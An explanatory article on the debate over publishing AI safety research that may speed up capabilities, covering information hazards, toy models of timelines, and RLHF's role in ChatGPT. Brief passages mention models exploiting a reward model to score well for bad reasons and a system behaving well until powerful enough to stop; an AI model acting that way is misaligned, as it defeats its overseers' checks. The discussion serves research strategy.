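# Should safety researchers publish work that could speed up AI? The debate over alignment and interpretability research

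## What the worry is, and the terms it uses

Research meant to make artificial intelligence safer sometimes also makes it more powerful, or shows other people how to. Since the late 2010s, safety researchers have argued over whether to publish such work, share it only with people they trust, or not do it at all. One example is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the company Anthropic whose stated motive was safety. Published in March 2022, it described how language models continue patterns from earlier in a text. That December, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used test tasks that the Anthropic study had linked to this skill to find out what a rival model design lacked, then built a new component to supply it. Their hybrid models predicted text better than standard models of the same size.

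Some safety researchers worry about this progress, although it is a success by the ordinary standards of science. They expect developers eventually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and they think it could be catastrophic if it arrives before anyone knows how to make it do what its makers intend. On that view, every advance in what AI can do leaves less time for safety research. Hiring more people may not make up for the lost time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of the problem, describes the work in its *2018 Update* (2018) as probably serial, meaning that researchers cannot clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others.

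Plenty of people in the field do not count faster progress as a harm. Many doubt that a catastrophe will happen. Others take the danger seriously but think that speed now can help, partly because they want capable models to study and partly because they worry about an "overhang", meaning unused room for fast progress, such as idle hardware or untried methods, that somebody could suddenly take up later. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, has argued that more investment in language models now "will significantly slow down progress later", because less easy progress will remain. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes this argument in *What just happened?* (2026) and objects that safety researchers have used it to defend speeding up methods, investment and public understanding, which leaves very little that could slow progress later. The disagreement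 depends on whether something that nobody can speed up, such as the supply of chips, will eventually limit AI progress. If it will, an early advance in methods mostly uses up room for progress that already existed. Otherwise, the advance compounds as people build further improvements on it.

The dispute is about publishing findings, meaning ideas, methods and results. It does not cover whether companies should let anyone download their trained models, or what they keep secret for commercial reasons.

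### The kinds of research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and on detecting when they do not. It ranges from mathematics about idealised agents to experiments on commercial chatbots. Researchers call the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system aligned the alignment tax. The tax is negative if an alignment method makes the system more useful. Companies then have good reason to adopt the method, but it also improves their product.

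Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and capabilities research aims to make systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Much machine learning work is neither capabilities research nor alignment research. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo uses the term "applications research" for the many projects that improve performance in a narrow domain and are unlikely to generalise far beyond it.

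Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a trained neural network. Programmers don't write these computations; they develop as training adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical settings. One example is the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied in transformers, the standard design for language models. One component attaches to each word a record of the word before it. Another uses those records to find what followed the current word last time, and makes the same continuation more likely. The team analysed 34 transformers during training and switched off individual components more than 50,000 times. They had causal evidence that this mechanism accounts for most of small models' ability to learn from context, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They hoped that understanding such mechanisms would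 help people fix safety problems in current models and foresee them in later ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the usual version, people compare several answers to the same request, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers they would prefer. Further training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Alignment researchers developed RLHF for language models partly as a step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. It also made chatbots much more pleasant to use, and researchers still disagree about how much it sped up AI as a whole.

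### Information hazards

The vocabulary for discussing dangerous findings comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False information falls outside the definition, however harmful it is. The paper catalogues ways that knowledge can cause harm, but expressly leaves open how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness.

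Some of Bostrom's categories fit AI research closely. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. The thought of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared developer, and a demonstration that something is possible may encourage others to replicate it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that are already public. This weakens a common defence of publication, that the idea was "already out there", because a method does more to speed up AI when a respected laboratory has just singled it out than when it is buried among thousands of papers. But Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also backfire, because they suggest that the idea is valuable.

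On the forums where much of this argument takes place, writers shorten "information hazard" to "infohazard" and use it for at least three things. It can mean information that harms the person who learns it, as a spoiler does to someone reading a novel, or information that harms everyone if it spreads, even though each person who learns it may profit. In discussions of AI research, it often means information that would bring powerful AI sooner, such as a trick for training networks faster. The meaning can easily change within a single document. *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which the AI safety company Conjecture published in July 2022, notes that people use the word both for harm to the hearer and for collective destruction, then adopts the narrower, AI-specific meaning.

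Confusing these meanings leads to bad reasoning about secrecy. A warning label protects readers from spoilers because they would rather not know them. It does nothing to contain a faster training method, because the people best placed to use the method will be the most eager to read about it. Almost everyone agrees that wide knowledge of the recipe for a plague would be bad, but a training method is hazardous only if faster AI progress is harmful, and the field disagrees about that, so calling the method an infohazard takes a side.

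Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wanted to reserve "infohazard" for information that a person would prefer not to hear. In Yudkowsky (2022), *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, he imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. An individual might well benefit from knowing it, by using or selling it, but society would rather that nobody knew. His more realistic example was the DNA sequence of smallpox. He complained that "infohazard" had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from its use for facts that injure the knower, and he feared that these would affect how people thought about the far more mundane matter of keeping destructive information from spreading. He first favoured "sociohazard", then preferred a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard", and in a second edit settled on "exfohazard".

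Only some writers adopted the new word, "exfohazard". One commenter, who had earlier proposed "cognitohazard" for information that harms the knower, replied that biodefence specialists still use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and should be left free to do so. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, Conjecture still used "infohazard" in a policy on which he had given feedback. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, an explainer from 2025, gives "exfohazard" the same meaning as Anders Sandberg's "external information hazard".

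### Side effects, deliberate work and misuse

A capabilities externality is a speed-up of AI capabilities that comes as a side effect of research done for another purpose, such as safety. The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) and borrows from economics, where an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. Truthfulness, one of the paper's examples, is a safety goal, but a model that gives true answers more often is also more capable for most purposes.

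The difference between an externality and deliberate capabilities work is purpose. Fu and colleagues set out to make a rival to the transformer perform better, so their work was capabilities research. The externality is whatever the earlier Anthropic study contributed to their success. Its size depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if a given person or group had not acted. Perhaps the Stanford-led team would have found equally good test tasks without Anthropic's help, since they credit one of their two tasks, at least in its basic form, to other work. Such questions can rarely be settled, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the paper had been withheld.

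Misuse is a different problem from a capabilities externality. Suppose a team publishes a way to make a chatbot ignore its safeguards so that developers can fix the weakness, and a criminal uses it before they have done so. Someone with bad intentions causes the harm, which corresponds to what Bostrom called an enemy hazard. A capabilities externality does not require bad intentions. It belongs with his development hazards, in which progress in a field of knowledge leads to technology with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. Both problems are called "dual-use", a label for anything that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes, but they call for different precautions. Checking readers' credentials may keep a method from criminals, but it will not prevent an externality when the most likely users are reputable engineers at universities and large companies.

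Some researchers favour closed sharing, in which a trusted group shares results freely among its members, who agree not to pass them on or use them for capabilities. Others would publish any finding that produces differential progress, meaning that it advances safety relative to capabilities. This test is more permissive than a ban on all work that speeds up AI, since a paper that does so a little can still pass if it helps safety a great deal. It also requires a forecast of both effects, usually made by the people who most want to publish.

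### The dispute since 2018

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, partly because it worried that insights into alignment could lead to insights about capabilities. Conjecture followed on 29 July 2022 with written rules for marking projects secret, private or public. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and its success made the worry that alignment work could advance capabilities much less hypothetical. Christiano defended his work on RLHF and played down its importance to ChatGPT, while critics such as Oliver Habryka disputed his account. By 2023 people were also debating interpretability research. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index of posts on that forum, lists a 10 May post asking whether such research could be harmful, an 18 May post on how to reason about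 dual-use alignment research, and a December link to an essay attacking the forum's whole idea of an infohazard. In August 2026 Ngo renewed the debate by arguing that alignment researchers had done so much to advance AI that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning. One researcher replied in the comments that his group had kept quiet in 2023 about several ways of getting more out of language models, and had received almost no credit for it.

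## Weighing a result's help to safety against its help to capabilities

Suppose a safety team has a finding that might also help somebody build a stronger model. The argument for withholding it goes like this:

1. Faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for safety research.
2. This finding would speed up capabilities if developers used it.
3. Publishing it would add to that speed-up, because developers would not otherwise get the finding as soon.
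4. The lost time would do more harm than the finding does good for safety.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and people in the field dispute every one of them.

Faster AI progress leaves less time for safety work, but a year with highly capable models to study, or to employ as researchers, might be worth several years without them. Some people therefore want to speed up particular skills on purpose. The essay *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* criticizes a proposal by Greenblatt and Stastny to bring forward the skills that AIs would need for safety research, so that AIs can take over that research before they reach more dangerous abilities. The essay argues that AIs are bad at safety research and at capabilities research for many of the same reasons, such as unreliability on tasks without a checkable answer, so a remedy would probably speed up both. Some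 safety strategies also need calendar time, including campaigning for a pause and developing ways to verify how others use their computing power. Better models do little to help a pause campaign, because the companies it opposes own the best ones.

Most findings would not help developers much. In a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, two commenters argued that people far from the leading companies tend to overrate their own ideas. Ideas are plentiful but knowledge of which ones work is scarce, and developers ignore most ideas that arrive without strong experimental evidence. This is a good reason not to agonise over a speculative blog post, but it is less reassuring for a team that has run the experiments, since its paper supplies the evidence developers want. The argument is also hard to reconcile with confidence in one's own research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*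 points out that it is hard to believe all at once that work on these capabilities is very tractable, that it overlaps with capabilities research, and that capabilities researchers have already found everything that is easy to find.

Even a useful finding makes little difference if somebody else would have published it within months. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) gives rough figures of 300,000 people working on AI and 300 on alignment, but one alignment researcher can still stand out. For example, only about 50 papers at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference, dealt with robustness in deep learning, meaning a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs. One good paper would be about a fiftieth of that output. Many of those papers were about present-day products, whereas somebody worried about superintelligence would look for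 the kind of robustness that very powerful systems need. The essay's guess is that these adjustments reduce the effective number of competitors to about 10. That figure is very uncertain, but the direction of the adjustment seems right. People who choose topics for their relevance to powerful AI will have fewer competitors, and the side effects of their work will matter more.

The remaining premise is about how the time lost compares with the help to safety. A small calculation helps show what that comparison depends on.

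### A calculation with invented figures

Say that safety research needs another S years, and that dangerous AI is K years away. Safety's margin is K minus S, which is positive if safety finishes first and negative if it finishes late. Publishing a result shortens the remaining safety work by a fraction s and the remaining time to dangerous AI by a fraction k. The margin then changes by

sS − kK.

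The following figures are made up. Let S be 10 years, K be 5 years and s be 1%. Safety saves a tenth of a year, or 36.5 days. The loss depends on k:

| Speed-up to capabilities (k) | Days safety gains | Days safety loses | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36.5 | 1.8 | +34.7 |
| 1% | 36.5 | 18 | +18 |
| 2% | 36.5 | 36.5 | 0 |
| 3% | 36.5 | 55 | −18 |

By this calculation, a result can speed up capabilities research by almost twice as large a percentage as safety research and still be worth publishing, because safety research has twice as many years of work left.

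That is too lenient. In the example, safety finishes five years late. If a result speeds up both sides by 1%, safety needs 9.9 years and dangerous AI arrives in 4.95, so safety still takes twice as long. The gap shrinks by 18 days, to 4.95 years, only because both timelines are shorter. No number of such results would let safety finish first. The smaller gap helps only if another event, such as an international pause, adds a fixed number of years to K.

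Gooen and Shovelain avoid this problem in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015) by counting units of research instead of years. If the world still needs 2,000 units of research to build a friendly AGI and 200 units to build any AGI at all, a project must yield more than 10 units of friendly AGI research for each unit of general AGI research to do net good. Among their hypothetical projects, a rat simulation with a ratio of 6 failed and a mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 passed. In the notation above, their test is that s must exceed k. A result with an s of 1% and a k of 1.5% would improve the margin by nine days but fail the test.

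Gooen and Shovelain use their second model to calculate how much safety research a single group must produce to make sure that friendliness comes first. With the same 10-to-1 requirement, and hardly any safety research elsewhere, a group that leaks nothing has to produce safety research at 10 times the rate at which the rest of the world produces AGI research. If each unit of its safety research leaks l units of AGI research, the multiple becomes 10/(1 − 10l), because the group must also make up for its own leaks. A leak of 0.05 doubles the requirement to 20 times the world's output. At 0.1, no amount of work is enough. They called these numbers "a bit depressing", though they suggested that safety research might be easier per unit because people have done so little of it.

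Both calculations assume that the outcome will be good if safety is ready by a single date and disastrous if it isn't. A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's article hoped this assumption was false, since people who had years to work with a developing AGI could correct it along the way. The calculations also leave out a publication's effects on recruitment, funding and regulation.

A more basic difficulty is that s and k depend on more than the result itself. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that whether a technical advance in safety helps or harms depends on who receives it and what they do with it. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares research to the "tech tree" of a strategy game, in which each discovery opens the way to others. Some paths lead to an aligned superintelligence first and others to an unaligned one. Whether a discovery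 is good therefore depends on what comes next on the tree and on what everyone else is trying to reach. A harmless method could become dangerous three years later, once somebody has supplied a missing piece.

Such estimates also leave room for self-deception. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* sensibly recommends judging work by its ratio of acceleration to alignment instead of sorting it into good and bad, but it also describes how this goes wrong. Someone joins an AI company to work on alignment, can't find a project with a good ratio, and settles for one whose ratio is just good enough to defend to friends.

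### Rare results and decisions that nobody can undo

In the table, a result with a k of 3% takes as many days from safety as thirty results with a k of 0.1%. If results vary this much or more, a few of them account for most of the damage. AI research probably has this kind of distribution, which statisticians call heavy-tailed, since most papers change nothing while the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer affected the whole field. A team that has published 29 papers without causing harm has therefore learned very little about whether the thirtieth will be harmful, particularly if it is the team's first major discovery.

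The argument is hard to apply because a few results also account for most of the benefits. The insight that would help safety most may well be the one that would advance capabilities most, and a team that withheld everything important would withhold its best safety work.

The stronger argument for caution is that a team can publish next year what it withholds today, but it cannot take back what it has published, because copies survive and anyone who remembers the method can rebuild it. Suppose a result speeds up safety by 1% and will probably speed up capabilities by 0.1%, but has a one in ten chance of speeding up capabilities by 20%, bringing dangerous AI a full year closer. Publishing at once would gain about 35 days nine times out of ten, but on average it would do slightly more harm than good because the rare loss is so large. Now suppose the team waits six months, finds out which case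 it is in, and publishes only if the result is safe. Publishing then still gains about 33 days, since most of the safety work that the result helps with lies ahead. The average gain, including the times when the team publishes nothing, is about 30 days.

The delay does little harm here only because the remaining work is long and the question gets settled during the six months. A team that shelves a paper and consults nobody will learn nothing from the delay, and will have kept the result from colleagues who could have built on it. For routine results, with no real chance of a very large k, even a short delay does more harm than good.

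### Work that people must do in sequence

Researchers often defend dual-use work by arguing that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, rejected most such defences in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He objected that one year of research effort is not always interchangeable with another. Some work can go faster if more people join in, but serial work of the kind that MIRI described takes a certain number of years however many people work on it.

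He illustrated this with a toy model. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each and cannot be sped up. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a result completed all the five-year pieces but brought AGI two years closer, the 25-year pieces would finish a year after AGI arrived, even though the result would look worthwhile to someone who only counted person-years.

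The same point changes the calculation for a result that speeds up both sides equally. With the earlier figures, a 1% speed-up on each side improved the margin by 18 days. But if the ten years of safety work are a single chain of insights, and the result helps only with work that people can do alongside it, the chain still takes ten years. Dangerous AI still arrives 18 days sooner, so the margin shrinks by that much. The s in the formula therefore has to measure how much sooner safety research will finish, which may have little to do with how much useful work the result contributes.

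Soares thought that theory was mostly sequential. New concepts like those of general relativity seem to take someone years of rethinking a subject, and sometimes a field needs a new generation that has grown up with its flawed ideas before anyone can see past them. Observing how current models behave is more parallel, because many people can do it at once. He was therefore more positive about theoretical work that might also advance capabilities, as long as researchers didn't publish large advances. He added that unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to bring AGI closer, but could bring it much closer if it does, because nobody else is about to have the same idea.

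Readers raised several good objections, and one asked whether building AGI might also require some sequential work. If it does, a result that helps only with the parallel work on alignment and AGI may bring neither closer. The questioner suspected that Soares expected AGI to need little sequential work, and the conclusion does depend on some such asymmetry between the two. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to doubt that asymmetry. It proposes that technological progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the means of dividing and coordinating the work. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are an example of the latter, because they let one project use more computing power at once. But if capabilities research has such bottlenecks, tools that relieve them could bring AGI closer too.

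Another reader noted that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical science, while engineering is far easier to do in parallel, as rapid wartime progress shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to solve it. People who expect practical alignment methods to work, with each generation of aligned models helping to align the next, will not accept that reply, since in their view there may be no parts of the problem that require 25 years of sequential work.

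A third commenter asked for numerical estimates, arguing that nearly everything people do has some effect on when AGI arrives and that other effects are often larger, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will build it. The commenter thought the most important period was the one between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence, and that each doubling of it might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Capabilities work by careful people could lengthen that period by keeping actual systems close to the limit of what is possible. One reply was that the period is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of. The two commenters disagree about how AGI will come about, and estimating a particular paper's effects will not resolve that. Soares, writing elsewhere as So8res, insisted that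 there was a real trade-off but left open whether the reasons for keeping research private should win out.

### "Publish nothing" and "ignore the side effects"

Some people would rather have a rule than estimate s and k for each result. Leake (2024) proposes the strictest one in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, arguing that nearly every idea about AI is potentially an exfohazard and should stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. Leake reasons that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, that far more people with far more money are working on the easier task, and that alignment researchers probably need outside ideas less. Almost any publication would therefore help the people working on the easier task more, and Leake thinks this is a reason not to publish even when the effect is small.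 Leake, who is head of research at Orthogonal, a group that works on the theory of agents, applies the same reasoning to products, and objects more to the public frenzy that followed when OpenAI sold access to its GPT models than to OpenAI building them.

If Leake is right about the direction, the point about small effects follows. But Leake admits that alignment researchers will find it harder to succeed without public communication, and that no system exists for sharing such work privately. Until one does, Leake advises researchers to keep their ideas to themselves. One critic replied that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people cannot do their best thinking in "paranoid secrecy". The critic also asked where the line would fall and whether Turing should have kept quiet, since even music generators and better models of how primates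 see attract money to AI.

One participant in a 2023 LessWrong argument over interpretability proposed the opposite rule. They reasoned that publishing is plainly good for relative progress because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. In their view, anyone who has decided not to work towards capabilities can ignore the side effects when choosing what to do, because these "probably don't matter ex ante". Many people are already trying to get more out of AI training, with limited success, so someone who isn't trying will rarely manage it.

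An opponent replied that much interpretability research comes from Anthropic, which has made no such decision, and that physicists who studied fission without thinking of weapons still helped make the bomb possible. The opponent guessed that publication norms could together change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, which might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The first participant accepted that norms could matter that much, but expected caution to slow interpretability too and thought this was a bad trade.

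Both rules are based on the fact that capabilities researchers vastly outnumber safety researchers, but they support opposite conclusions. A large audience makes it more likely that somebody will find a use for a given paper, but a large field also produces so many papers that one more usually makes little difference. Which effect is larger depends on whether the particular paper contains something that capabilities researchers want and would not soon have found themselves.

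*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues against refusing all dual-use work, which would make sense only if every route to safe AI passed through something worse. It also argues against never holding back, which would mean ignoring foreseeable consequences. It advises researchers to ask who else would want to use a method and what they would do with it, and mostly to avoid research that would be harmful to publish. Its main evidence that a project's side effects are not always negligible amid everyone else's work is RLHF, which Christiano worked on to help alignment before profit-seeking companies adopted it.

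## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how much did it speed up AI?

RLHF began as alignment research and was later used to train ChatGPT, so it is the obvious test case for these arguments. Some of the people involved have estimated how much it sped up AI. Their estimates range from a few days to about four months, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### How it works

After its initial training, or pretraining, a language model continues text, which isn't the same as doing what somebody asks. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote more requests for stories instead of a story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that would write the story. OpenAI built InstructGPT in three steps.

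The team first had contractors write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers like them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning. A developer could stop there, and much of the later argument is about how much worse the product would have been if the team had.

Next came comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. From these pairs the team trained a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training fits the numbers to this rule, where r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B:

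probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores 1 point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers new prompts and learns from the reward model's scores. Nobody has to read these answers, which keeps the method affordable. But the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a model that pushes hard enough for a high score will find answers that score well for bad reasons. The team therefore had the model maximise

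r − β log(p/q)

where p is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, q is the probability that the supervised model would have given to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The further the model drifts from what it learned by imitation, the more it pays. The team also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because RLHF alone made the model worse at several standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. That loss was an alignment tax, and the mixing removed most of it.

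Later methods are simpler. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several, including Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the model using people's preferences without first training a separate reward model.

### A first step towards debate and amplification

Researchers had been training systems on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach work with modern neural networks. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of an Atari game or a simulated robot, and picked the better one. Most of the tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback to teach. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for, from about an hour of feedback.

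The team linked the difficulty of writing such rules to the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values. They also wrote that overcoming this difficulty "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". So RLHF's developers knew from the start that it could make AI more useful.

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate what a system does and train it to do things they rate highly. He expected this to run into trouble once people could no longer tell good actions from bad ones, or once a system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop behaving well. Several proposals tried to solve the first problem by having AI help the human judge. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving championed, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one won. In iterated amplification, Christiano's own proposal,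 a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants, and the next model learns from the combined result.

These proposals all require a model to learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought this was impractical, and so had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. RLHF was meant to convince them that it was practical.

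An early attempt to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models, in mid-2017, was not promising enough to scale up. Irving then joined OpenAI and started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method on text summarisation until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team then applied it to products, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

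ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, and inherited much of its code. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recounts in *What just happened?* that John Schulman's team was then building WebGPT, and that Schulman justified it partly as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A researcher who was around the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

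### The small model that raters preferred

In the most quoted result about RLHF, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. They still preferred the smaller model's answers when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt containing examples of instructions being followed.

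This baseline matters because people cite the result for more than it can support. When Ngo quotes it against Christiano, he mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model was trained with supervised fine-tuning. It's an easy mistake to make, since the chart that presents the result scores every model against a 175-billion-parameter supervised model. The hundredfold figure reflects the combined effect of demonstrations and RLHF, so it doesn't show how much RLHF added to demonstrations.

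In another comparison from the same work, InstructGPT's answers beat those of the supervised model about 73% of the time. By the preference rule above, that is a lead of one point. This is a clear improvement, but much less dramatic than a factor of a hundred.

Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, raised an objection that applies to both figures. She suggested to Ngo that the result was probably overfit, because InstructGPT had been trained to please the people who then judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly tested for this. They hired a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. In a related experiment, reward models were right 72.4% of the time when predicting the choices of raters whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6%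 of the time for other raters.

So the model had learned more than the quirks of forty contractors, but it could still have learned what contractors in general like to see in an answer, which is not always what makes an answer good. For instance, InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and OpenAI suspected this was because it had told raters to reward humility. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was also slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size on a standard test. Raters preferred its answers to those of a model a hundred times larger, but that doesn't show it could do more. Ngo first thought that overfitting changed little, then conceded in a comment that it could bring the figure "a long way down".

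### Christiano's defence and Habryka's replies

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed it in the comments.

Christiano claimed that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitation learning worked nearly as well and that cruder tricks could fix many obvious problems. Habryka said he was very confused by this, because ChatGPT had just succeeded and RLHF was about the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He gave more weight to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and to let anyone use it easily. In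 his view, the public had suddenly noticed how good language models had become.

Habryka overstated his case, because GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was considerably more capable than GPT-3. Christiano's point about cruder tricks also has some support, since InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons but only 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. But the InstructGPT paper is awkward for Christiano, who co-wrote it, because it suggests that RLHF was commercially important. It argued that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, and the final training run used less than 2% of the compute needed to pretrain GPT-3. The paper concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones.

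Christiano also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that the more valuable it became, the more certain this was. He reasoned that because safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, their side effects were likely to be small. Habryka replied that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the long period between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also accused some defenders of RLHF of inconsistency, since they had told him earlier that the work mattered because it probably wouldn't happen without them.

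Christiano's third argument was that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He preferred a world in which the training run for a transformative AI system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because spending that starts low has more room to jump. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. He compared deliberately keeping AI unhelpful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public would hate taxes more.

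However, Habryka's main worry about ChatGPT was that it had drawn in new competitors as well as bringing powerful AI closer. He considered Microsoft and Google, which were now "doubling down", less careful than the existing leaders, and thought their involvement would make regulation much harder. One reader replied that large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals. But if Habryka is right, an early awakening not only uses up slack but also adds competitors who stay in the race after the slack runs out.

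Finally, Christiano argued that harder alignment work needs RLHF first, because debate and similar methods use the same technical ingredients. He added that it is difficult to interest anyone in how RLHF might eventually fail if nobody has built it, and that a field that avoids every problem whose solution would be useful will have little practical experience when it needs some. Habryka pointed out that RLHF lets developers train a model towards almost any target, which was why Christiano worked on it. But a property that helps alignment researchers this much will usually help product teams too. In this case, it let a company stop its chatbot from saying controversial things, which Habryka thought had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

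It is less clear how much the later methods gained. Christiano said the most compelling argument against his impact was that most of the follow-up work did not succeed with models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have studied methods better suited to small models while waiting for others to develop RLHF. Ngo is harsher. He writes that, to a first approximation, the "next thing" after RLHF never came, because companies handed more of the evaluation to AI systems instead of finding principled ways for people to check them.

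### Dollars, weeks and days

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he attributed most of this to RLHF. Christiano thought the figure totally unreasonable until it turned out that they were counting different things. Christiano was counting the money going into companies like OpenAI, while Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including inside companies such as Google. Habryka guessed that this total would be between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023.

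Habryka guessed that AI investment might vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on how well products did. Product performance would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. He thought this share was about right for the most successful AI product so far. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

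Christiano had objected that crediting every important event this generously would make the effects add up to far more than the total. He later noticed that this objection was flawed, because independent effects partly cancel when some raise investment and others lower it. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². He was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%.

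The remaining disagreement was about how much sooner the extra investment would bring AGI. If AI investment grows by 50% a year, a permanent increase of 2–5% brings each level of spending forward by two and a half to six weeks. AGI would come forward by less than that if it also depends on things that money can't quickly buy. Christiano guessed that a lasting increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. Allowing for other effects, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI and so did three to five times as much to bring it closer. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race between companies.

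Long after publishing his defence, Christiano added a footnote estimating his own effect on AI progress. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. This fits his statement that he had perhaps shortened timelines by a few days, since three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten.

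| Estimate | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
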